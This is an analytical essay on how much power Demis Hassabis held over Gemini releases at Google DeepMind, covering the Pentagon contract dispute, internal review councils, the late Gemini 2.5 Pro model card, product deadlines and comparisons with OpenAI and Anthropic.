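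The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Turner spent two months trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms. His 25-page proposal included contract language that ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defense. It also called for a review body to advise on each contract. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would hold two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but the company would have to disclose that in a yearly report to its AI staff.

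On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed keen but expected an answer to take months. Turner pointed out that there might not be that much time, and got no reply.

Google signed the agreement on Monday 27 April. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that the agreement let the military use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", on the same terms as OpenAI and xAI. Turner considers Google's version weaker than OpenAI's, because its language on autonomous weapons and surveillance is limited to what "should not" happen and isn't binding. Managers had repeatedly told staff that Google wouldn't give in. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

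Around 600 employees had signed a letter to Pichai against the Pentagon deal. They argued that the only way to be sure of avoiding harm was to reject classified work altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. That is a stronger demand than Turner's, but there is a practical reason for it, because Google can't easily find out how the military is using a model once it runs on a classified network.

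This time the protest didn't work. Google's leaders told staff in a memo that they did such work "proudly", according to Fortune (2026). Current and former employees said that workers had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. On 1 May, the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

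London staff then began a union drive, which Nolan described as the first formal attempt to organize a frontier AI laboratory. She traced it to the removal of the prohibitions in February 2025, which had angered many engineers. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would represent.

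Turner left on 9 June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she also objected to Google's contract with Israel. Her concern was how people would use existing models in current wars. Hassabis warns less about that danger than about biological attacks or runaway AGI.

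### Overruled or persuaded?

The public record mostly shows that Hassabis's views changed. In 2014, he wanted no military use of DeepMind's technology, and by 2025 he was calling some military use a duty. He put his name to the new principles, defended them twice to journalists and told his staff a year later that he was comfortable. He gave the same reasons throughout, and they refer to real changes in the world.

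Statements like these are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The head of a subsidiary who had lost the argument in private would probably have said similar things in public, and Hassabis had lost to Pichai before, over DeepMind's independence. His reasons also fit the Pentagon agreement badly. They support helping democracies defend themselves against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Google could have written a contract limited to that. Instead, it signed one that covers any lawful purpose, with no binding restriction on the autonomous weapons that Hassabis says he opposes.

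So Hassabis may have been persuaded about military work in general and overruled about the terms, though there is no direct evidence that he was overruled. He sent Turner's proposal to the policy staff, perhaps out of sympathy or perhaps just because he was busy and the document was long. Turner heard that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal. He says that of the prominent people he approached, only Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, did anything visible. Dean had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

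Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, which lends some support to Hassabis's confidence in the company's review committees. But a committee knows what a drone contract is for, whereas it can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses that the Pentagon never has to describe.

Turner also quotes Hassabis's explanation to his biographer. Hassabis at first wanted to make AI safe in a "trustless" way, meaning that it wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. Later he focused on building "real trust" inside Google, so that he would be at the table when a safety question came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon agreement and has nothing to show for it. Perhaps the terms would have been worse without him, but Turner thinks they were close to the worst he could imagine.

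This preference for trust may also help explain why Hassabis has said so little about model cards. A card is mainly useful to people who aren't involved in safety decisions and have no particular reason to trust those who are. Someone who expects to settle safety questions privately with colleagues he respects can care a great deal about the answers and still not think it urgent to publish them.

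Turner argued that anyone who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons had three honest choices after the agreement: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it, or resign. Dean left Google in August but did not publicly give the agreement as a reason. Hassabis stayed as chair, and there is no public sign that he has explained how the agreement fits the pledge.

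## How much power did Hassabis have over Gemini releases?

Hassabis ran the unit that built Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google owned the unit and Pichai could overrule him. Even if Hassabis had cared a great deal about model cards, he might not have had the power to get one published. On the available evidence, he could very probably have had a card ready by launch day, and could probably have delayed the launch by a few weeks. Nobody outside Google knows whether he tried either.

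Management researchers call the range of actions open to a leader *managerial discretion*. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed the idea in 1987 to settle a dispute between theorists who thought leaders' choices decide what happens to an organization and those who thought past investments, habits and legal barriers keep it on the same course whoever leads it. They argued that how much a leader's choices matter depends on the leader's situation, and tried to work out which situations leave a leader with options.

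Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015) explain in *Managerial Discretion* that the two researchers traced discretion to the industry, the organization and the leader. Leaders have more room when the market is growing, demand is volatile and competing products differ a lot. They have less when a few companies dominate, regulation is heavy, or rivals or suppliers are powerful. Inside the organization, spare cash and talent create options, while size, age, fixed routines and insiders who prefer the status quo leave fewer. The leader's psychology matters because people have to notice an option before they can use it. Chief executives who believe events are mostly outside their control tend to follow competitors, while those who believe the opposite innovate more and take bigger risks.

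Hassabis's position was mixed on these measures. The AI market was growing fast in 2025 with little regulation, but his competitors were strong. Google had plenty of money but also a lot of bureaucracy, and Wangrow and colleagues cite it as an example of a company with both.

The theory is more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to measure anyone's power. Wangrow and colleagues searched the leading management journals and found more than 500 articles, many of which used the term only as a convenient way to frame an argument. Few studies had tested the theory's predictions, and almost all dealt with the top executives of whole companies, though the reviewers think much of the theory also applies to division heads.

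The head of a subsidiary has an extra constraint, because a superior sets many of the limits on their power. Pichai could reverse Hassabis's decisions, move teams into or out of Google DeepMind, change its budget, or replace Hassabis. A company's own chief executive answers to a board, but boards rarely step in over a single product. But a subsidiary's head can also have informal leverage. If losing that person would hurt the parent company, its leaders will hesitate to overrule them.

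### What DeepMind kept in the sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale to Google, and seems to have got unusually good terms. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity, with access to Google's money and computing power but without giving up control. Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create under a panel called the Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

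Neither company has published the contract, which was separate from the ban on military uses, or named the board's members. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's questions about the agreement, so it is unclear how the board was supposed to reach decisions or who would decide that a system counted as AGI. Even if Hodson's sources were entirely right, the board would have had little to do with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the agreement covered AGI and not ordinary products.

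Hassabis also had informal power. Many employees felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and Google wanted them at DeepMind rather than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes brought good publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Google co-founder Larry Page, who was Alphabet's chief executive at the time, was sympathetic, partly because he had long been interested in AI.

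But DeepMind depended on Alphabet's money. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone, and lost £282 million. Its freedom therefore depended largely on how much Alphabet was willing to fund. Some of the goodwill also came from Page personally, and Hassabis could not count on the same sympathy after Pichai replaced Page.

Hodson wrote that Google had not interfered much by 2019, with one worrying exception. In November 2018, Google had announced its own health-care division, although DeepMind already had one working with British hospitals.

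### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders evidently thought the sale terms did not protect them enough, because they spent years asking Google for more protection. They wanted an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, like those nonprofit groups use. Their reason, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), was that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on.

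Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told his staff on a video call. Parmy Olson broke the story in May and discussed it in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. From then on, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind still said it had operational autonomy.

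That was a much weaker position than having all three founders on the Ethics Board. It is not public whether the new board replaced the old one or existed alongside it. Either way, the years of negotiation suggest that DeepMind didn't already have the protection it wanted. The 2014 contract may have protected less than Hodson's source believed, or it may have protected only a finished AGI, when DeepMind's leaders also wanted protection for the research leading up to one.

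Hassabis relied on trust inside Google partly because the company had refused the legal structure that would have made trust less necessary.

### From laboratory to product unit

Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team. The merger made Hassabis responsible for Google's most capable general AI systems. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described it as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind.

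Hassabis shared leadership of the most important project, though. He and Pichai announced that Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since its early years, would become the company's chief scientist and report to Pichai. Dean would lead the most critical technical projects in AI, starting with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. So when the Gemini project began, one of its leaders reported to Hassabis's boss rather than to Hassabis.

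The merger also left some safety staff outside Google DeepMind. Google Research kept its responsible-AI teams, under James Manyika. In April 2024, Pichai announced a reorganization in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, saying it would simplify decisions and speed up work. He moved all the teams that built large models into Google DeepMind, which would also become the single point of access for product groups that wanted to use the models. The responsible-AI teams moved there too, to be closer to where the models were built. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group, where Pichai said the company was investing more in testing.

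Hassabis gained staff whose job was to examine models, but people outside his unit also examined them. Pichai argued that the change would make it clearer who was accountable. It could also have made this less clear, since each group could assume the other was dealing with a problem.

In October 2024, the team behind the Gemini app also joined Google DeepMind. By March 2025, Hassabis had fewer protections against Google than he had negotiated in 2014, but he ran a much larger part of the company. His unit built the model, employed many of the people who tested it, and included the team that would release it to the public.

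### Who could stop a launch in March 2025?

Google described its approval process three times in a year, each time in different words. In February 2025, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI examined the test results, safeguards and remaining risks "before making a launch decision". In the April model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google attributed the decision to the Responsibility and Safety Council. By February 2026, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approved model releases.

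These may be different names for much the same group of people, or Google may have changed the process. In the two versions that name a body, it belongs to Google DeepMind. In a post on AGI safety on 2 April, eight days after the launch, Google DeepMind (2025) described the Responsibility and Safety Council as an internal review group. The council that made the release decision was therefore part of Hassabis's own organization, and his chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was one of its co-chairs.

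The post also covers the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder. That council studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. It works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, but Google DeepMind does not say that the AGI council can approve a launch.

Both councils also appear in the version of the Frontier Safety Framework that applied in March 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, has an unofficial copy titled *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). When a model passes an alert threshold, one or more councils review and approve the response plan. These can include both Google DeepMind councils and a compliance council from Google's Trust and Safety group. If a model reaches a critical capability level, a governance body must accept the case that it is safe before it becomes generally available.

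That last rule could not have stopped the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model had not reached a critical level and the release was not general availability. The Responsibility and Safety Council could still refuse to approve it under Google's ordinary launch process, but the policy for the most severe risks gave nobody a veto at this stage. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, and version 3.1 has a section on governance (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

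Products go through a separate review. In 2025, Google had launch requirements for applications, with stricter ones for products open to children, and said that the results of safety, privacy and security tests informed those launch decisions. So when the Gemini app team offered the model to all users on 29 March, somebody had probably approved both the model and its use in the app.

The table shows what each person or group could probably have done about the date. Much of it is inference from job titles and official descriptions.

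| Person or group | Position in March 2025 | Probable power over the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Could overrule everyone else |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Could delay the launch unless Pichai objected |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, who announced the model | A large say in whether the model was ready |
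| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's review group for releases | Could withhold approval, at least on paper |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind's advisers on AGI risk | Could recommend a delay |
| Trust and Safety | Google's central safety group, outside Google DeepMind | Unknown for this launch |
| Product managers | In charge of Gemini as a product, including the app | Could propose dates and hold back their own products |
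| Google Cloud | Sells Google's models to businesses | Probably little, since the model opened first in the app and AI Studio |

Google has not said who chose 25 March, who took part in the final decision, or whether anyone objected. It also has not said whether Hassabis sat on the Responsibility and Safety Council or could overrule it, whether anyone consulted Pichai, or whether the council has ever refused to approve a release. The council's history of refusals would be the most useful of these to know. If it has a veto but has never used it, it may be doing its job through earlier advice, or it may simply approve whatever the product teams have scheduled.

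The clearest evidence that someone could hold a model back is that Google kept Deep Think from general release in May 2025 while it did more safety testing. Deep Think was an extra mode for a model already in use, so delaying it was easier than delaying a new flagship model. It is also unknown who made the decision.

Still, Hassabis would have been hard to overrule on a short delay. He had won a Nobel Prize five months earlier, many of his staff were loyal to him, and a leak that Google had launched a model over his safety objections would have been very embarrassing. Pichai could have accepted a launch in mid-April. If Hassabis had wanted to hold the model back for six months, or until a government approved it, Pichai could have refused and would probably have won.

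### A document takes less power than a delay

Hassabis could have had a seven-page card ready on 25 March, without delaying anything, by asking for a draft in February. His unit ran most of the tests, and the benchmark scores that filled much of the card were ready for the launch post. He would not have needed a new rule either. In its February report, Google had already listed technical reports and model cards among the governance requirements for models. It also said that it published cards for its most capable models, but it didn't say when.

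Google DeepMind also had an executive in charge of this kind of work, Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance. In an interview for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), seven weeks before the launch, he argued that because the company was at the forefront of AI capabilities, it had to be at the forefront of responsibility and safety too.

Publishing the card sooner may have been harder for Hassabis than it looks. Lawyers and press officers elsewhere in Google may have had to approve it. Tulsee Doshi's explanation that experimental models didn't get cards may have reflected a company policy. If Pichai or someone close to him had set that policy, Hassabis would have needed their agreement to change it. No one has said who set any such policy, or whether it existed before reporters asked about the missing card.

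A more serious difficulty is that a deadline for a document works only if someone is prepared to delay the launch for it. If the model card had not been ready on the morning of 25 March, Hassabis would have had to either launch without it or tell Pichai that the company's best model had to wait. Publishing the card on time would then have required the power to delay the launch. But the delay would have been only days for a short card, and starting the card early would have made even that unlikely.

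If the tests for dangerous capabilities were unfinished on 25 March, as some critics suspected, no manager could have published the results that day. Google published them 34 days later. Waiting for them might have meant delaying the release by a month, which was much more to ask of Pichai than to publish the model card on time.

The safety documents for Gemini 3 came out much faster in November 2025, and Google later wrote that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. Hassabis had the same job and the same boss then, so his position as head of a subsidiary can't by itself have made timely documents impossible. But he wasn't necessarily responsible for the improvement. The parliamentarians' letter had come out in between, and the change could have come from Pichai, lawyers or the staff who wrote the reports.

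It is also possible that Hassabis never thought about the card. In Hambrick and Finkelstein's theory, a leader can fail to use a power by not noticing an occasion for it. A chief executive with a new flagship model, thousands of other decisions and a drug-discovery company to run could easily have left the card to someone else. There is no public account of Hassabis deciding to do without the card, or of him asking for it and being refused, which would be the best evidence that he lacked the power.

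### The handover of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody inherited the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

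Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company. The memos by Pichai and Hassabis describe Hassabis's role in Gemini as advising the people who run it. In some companies a chair has real power because the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, but the memos do not mention a board with that power over Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis seems to have given up that day any decision rights he had over releases.

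Hassabis wrote that the decision was his. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role like this, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on work outside the company. Both statements may be accurate, but executives nearly always describe departures in friendly terms, so the memos are weak evidence about who wanted this one.

Hassabis wrote in his memo that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". He did not say how long. If this was already true in early 2025, Kavukcuoglu, who announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have made most of the practical decisions about its release, and the parliamentarians may have written to the wrong person. But Hassabis still had the authority to step in.

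Three Google DeepMind engineers, who asked for anonymity, also told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They thought that losing a chief executive without getting a new one meant losing some independence. One called it a "small step" in a trend that was already under way. Another said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A third could not remember ever seeing him walk around the area where people worked on Gemini, and contrasted him with Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had come out of retirement and was closely involved.

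A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. The spokesperson said that Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The spokesperson also denied that Hassabis was absent, saying he was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and worked across both time zones.

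Three engineers are a small sample, and they spoke at a bad time. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, prominent colleagues had left, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that some people at the company blamed low morale for part of the delay. The engineers' descriptions of Hassabis's absence are also from 2026 and may not apply to spring 2025.

On independence, though, the engineers have the better case. Google promised autonomy in research, which is not the same as a say over releases. Pichai had just replaced a famous founder who had his own following with Kavukcuoglu, an executive whose title placed him in Google's ordinary hierarchy. Pichai would find it easier to overrule Kavukcuoglu, though he may be equally firm about safety. According to Axios, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and also that they had to work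 with "absolute intention and velocity".

Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Some of the drop was probably due to Jeff Dean, who was leaving at the same time to start a company, but it suggests that investors valued the departing leaders. A parent company has reason to listen to someone whose exit could hurt its share price. Hassabis could have used that leverage over a release only if Pichai believed he might leave, and there is no sign that he ever threatened to.

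### Did the merger cost him power?

Hassabis's career at Google can look like a long loss of control, from the ethics board to the handover. Pichai changed what the unit included in 2023 and again in 2024, without needing the kind of agreement DeepMind's founders had given in 2014. On this view, the late model card was another result of Google's control.

Before the merger, Hassabis had very little say over what Google sold. Albergotti wrote that DeepMind worked separately within Google for years. Google's Brain team built its own models, and other parts of the company turned them into products. If Google had released a chatbot without a safety document in 2019, nobody would have written to Hassabis about it. After the merger, every Gemini model came from his unit, and by May 2026 even Google Maps was using one of the unit's systems.

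Both descriptions are correct, because Hassabis became less able to act without Pichai's consent while his decisions came to affect far more people. That wider influence matters more for publishing a model card. A chief executive who controls the model, most of the testing and the app team can get a short document out on time, even if his boss can overrule him on larger matters.

More autonomy might not have made Google DeepMind more open. In 2019, when DeepMind still had much of its freedom, some of its researchers complained to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper. The company was worried about frightening the public with talk of AGI. Its health division was more open and had set up a panel of outside reviewers to oversee its work with British hospitals. But that was Mustafa Suleyman's project, and it dealt with patients' data, where a mistake could break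 the law.

The influence also came with constraints. As head of a research laboratory, Hassabis could delay a publication without doing Google much harm. As head of the unit that supplied Google's main AI products, he was responsible for shipping them, so any delay he ordered would also count against him. He could also no longer hope for a legal structure that would let DeepMind refuse Google outright. That kind of independence might have allowed him to keep DeepMind's technology out of the Pentagon agreement, if he had wanted to, but he didn't need it to publish a model card on time.

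## Did product deadlines cause the delays?

Google was in a hurry when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Pichai was proud of it. It is harder to show that the hurry made the model card late. Google hasn't blamed its schedule, and a year later it let another flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, miss three release dates.

### The code red

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next month Google's management declared a "code red". Someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad, and Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that ads brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before its conference in May 2023. The reassigned staff included people who normally looked for problems in products.

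*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal, draws on interviews with 18 current and former workers. According to these workers, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Gennai suggested that a score of 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, though engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety.

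In March 2023, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai said that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch".

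Two years later, Tulsee Doshi gave a very similar reason for the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. By then, calling a product "experimental" was an established way for Google to launch it before finishing the usual work. This habit did not start with Hassabis, because Bard came out a month before the merger that put him in charge of Google's main models. Employees disagreed about how much harm the rush was doing. Some told Bloomberg that Google's safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

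### A Tuesday in March

By 2025, Google was boasting about its speed. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, the published version of his speech at the company's developer conference on 20 May, said Google used to save its best models for the conference but was now "just as likely to ship" its "most intelligent model on a Tuesday in March". Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tuesday, 25 March. Pichai also said Google was "shipping faster than ever" and showed a timeline titled "Shipping at a relentless pace".

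Google did release models quickly. It announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Over the next 13 months it released the Gemini 2.0 generation and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then released new versions in May and June 2025 and Gemini 3 in November. The Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users by the time of Pichai's speech.

But Pichai's speech also counts against the simplest version of the deadline theory. The conference was the obvious deadline for a new flagship model, and Google launched eight weeks before it. Google could have waited for the model card, published on 16 April, and still launched almost five weeks before the conference. It may have had an internal deadline that it never announced, but Pichai described a preference for releasing each model as soon as it was good enough.

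That preference could itself delay a document. The people writing the model card can plan around a fixed launch date, but if the launch comes whenever the model is ready, they may get only a few days' notice. This is a guess about how Google works, but it fits Pichai's description better than a fixed deadline does.

Sergey Brin had also been pushing the Gemini staff to go faster. In a memo in late February 2025, less than four weeks before the release, he recommended coming into the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune later noted that company policy at the time required only three days a week in the office. Brin thought Google could win the race to AGI if it could "turbocharge" its efforts. He warned against working more than 60 hours, but employees may find it hard to ignore a co-founder's recommendation.

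Long hours are only indirect evidence about why the card was late, since people working 60 hours a week could also have finished it sooner. But the memo does show how much pressure the people who built Gemini 2.5 Pro were under just before its release.

Brin pushed again in public at the May conference, where he turned up unannounced at an interview with Hassabis. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," he said, according to VentureBeat. When the interviewer asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", or deliberately aiming low. Hassabis argued that current systems were too inconsistent to count as AGI, because one person could find an obvious flaw in minutes. He said it should take a team of experts a couple of months to find one in a real AGI.

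Brin and Hassabis disagreed about what AGI is and when it will come, but that doesn't show they disagreed about when Google should release a model. VentureBeat saw in this disagreement a tension between speed and science that might define Google's future, which is a lot to infer from two forecasts that may be only a year or two apart. Hassabis had himself described the contest with OpenAI as "wartime", so it would be a mistake to assume that Brin pressed for launches while Hassabis tried to hold them back.

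### From a launch to a late card

From the start, critics blamed the rush to release models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and best, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston said that if companies couldn't keep even their most basic transparency promises, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Fortune reported that when the card came out a week later, he called it part of a "race to the bottom".

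Bankston inferred the cause from the result, but a company with plenty of time can also neglect a document. Blaming the schedule requires an explanation of how a launch date could have delayed the card. A plausible one follows.

Google's staff can't run their final tests until the model stops changing, so the last results arrive shortly before launch. Someone then writes them up in the model card. Safety specialists check the draft for mistakes and for details that could help an attacker, lawyers check it against the company's promises, and press officers consider how the media might report it. If the model is ready before the card, Google must delay the launch or release the model without the card, and labeling the model experimental gives Google a reason to release it. After the launch, the card has no public deadline, and the people who could finish it have another version of the model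 to work on.

Only parts of this account have direct evidence behind them.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google wants the model out quickly | Pichai's speech, and the Gemini app team's wish to get the model out "asap" | Documented |
| The last safety tests finish close to launch | Google uses different tests at different points in development, but has not dated those for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Inferred |
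| Safety, legal and communications staff review the card | Google DeepMind has layers of approval for research papers; nobody has described the process for cards | Inferred |
| The experimental label lets the launch go first | Doshi's explanation, and the launch of Bard in 2023 | Documented |
| The card then waits until staff have time for it | Google's index has cards for three models dated within a week in April 2025, which suggests a backlog | Inferred |

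Google said in a 2024 update that its development and assurance evaluations apply at different stages. A company spokesperson said staff had completed both before Gemini 2.5 Pro was released. If so, the results existed on 25 March, and Google only had to write them up and get approval.

Twenty-two days is a long time to finish such a short card. Perhaps the reviewers were slow, or perhaps nobody started on the card until after the launch, in which case the main problem was that nobody was required to have it ready. Haste also doesn't explain much about why Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card, since Google was already selling it as a finished product.

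The schedule better explains the missing results from dangerous-capability tests. If staff were still running those tests on 25 March, as some critics suspected, the decision to launch that day caused the delay.

### Limits on research papers

Google DeepMind was also under pressure to keep useful information from competitors. A week after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Financial Times reported that the unit had made it harder for its researchers to publish, by introducing tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of its report.

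Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is odd if its only aim was to beat OpenAI.

These limits applied to research papers, and there is no evidence that Google used them for model cards. A tight schedule would make a document late, whereas efforts to protect secrets or a reputation would make it thin, however long staff had to write it. The April card was both late and thin, but 12 days later Google published its hacking results, including the warning that a revised model might soon reach a critical capability level. A company trying to hide such information from its rivals would be unlikely to publish it.

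The publication limits may have had a less direct influence. In a unit where authors must justify every publication, people get used to waiting for approval, and a model card could end up waiting like everything else. Unlike the push for faster launches, this pressure came at least partly from inside the unit Hassabis ran, which introduced the limits. It isn't public whether he asked for them.

Critics at the time worried mostly about the effect on science. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) covered one critic, the head of a European startup. The restrictions may also have led some staff to leave Google. Fortune (2026) reported a study by Zeki, whose researchers thought the restrictions had weakened one of the unit's main attractions for people who care about research. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25%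 went to Anthropic.

### The model that missed its dates

Google missed several product deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, which suggests that such deadlines don't determine what happens at the company.

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to ship it "next month". It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but specified only these two. The third may have been the conference itself. *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says many people had expected Google to release the model there. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, as Mills reported, and went on to Gemini 4 Argon instead.

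The main problem was coding. Pal (2026) reported in *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* that the model had missed internal coding goals. In late June, Google updated Gemini's training data to improve its programming, but the results were disappointing, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Google also rejected candidate versions that didn't improve enough on its cheaper Flash models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

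Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to make coding a priority. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A spokesperson conceded that Google needed to improve in coding. Six current and former employees told Axios that low morale had also contributed to the delay, which Google denied, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). Bloomberg's sources mentioned the many internal groups Google had to consider before a launch, and the work of fitting a model into Search, Maps and YouTube. Google was also discussing the model's capabilities and safety standards with the US government, so quality may not have been the only reason for the delay.

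The delay hurt Google. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 3.2% on the day of the Bloomberg report, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, mocked Google on X with "gemini who?" Google put up with this for months, even though its chief executive had publicly given a date. Holding back Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks in 2025 to finish its model card would have done very little harm by comparison, especially if Google had not yet announced a date.

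The delay shows that Google couldn't truthfully have called a postponement impossible, but it doesn't prove that Google would have postponed a launch for a safety document. Google had a commercial reason to delay this one, because a flagship model that wrote worse code than its rivals would have sold badly and embarrassed the company. A missing model card wouldn't have hurt sales. Google's decision to hold back Deep Think for safety tests in May 2025 is better evidence that it would sometimes wait for safety reasons.

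Google's incentives also differed between the two years. In March 2025, its model beat rivals on most of the tests people cared about, and Google risked losing that lead every week it waited. In July 2026, its model was behind, so it gained little by launching. If this is how Google decides when to launch, the pressure is strongest when a model is unusually capable, which is also when outsiders most need to see the safety results.

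Google was meanwhile releasing its smaller models faster than ever. It released four Flash models in the 106 days to 2 September 2026, the last only three weeks after the one before. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several research teams can test changes at the same time. At that rate, a card as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have appeared at about the same time as the next model. Yet Google's index dates the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, the day the model came out. Google can therefore publish a card on launch day even when it is releasing models quickly, though this card was probably easier to produce than one for a new flagship because staff could reuse much of the previous card.

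### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Google's rivals faced the same competition in early 2025 but handled their safety documents differently. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its safety document on 25 February. That 23-day lag was one day longer than Google's. Anthropic published long safety documents for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 on the days it released them, 24 February and 22 May.

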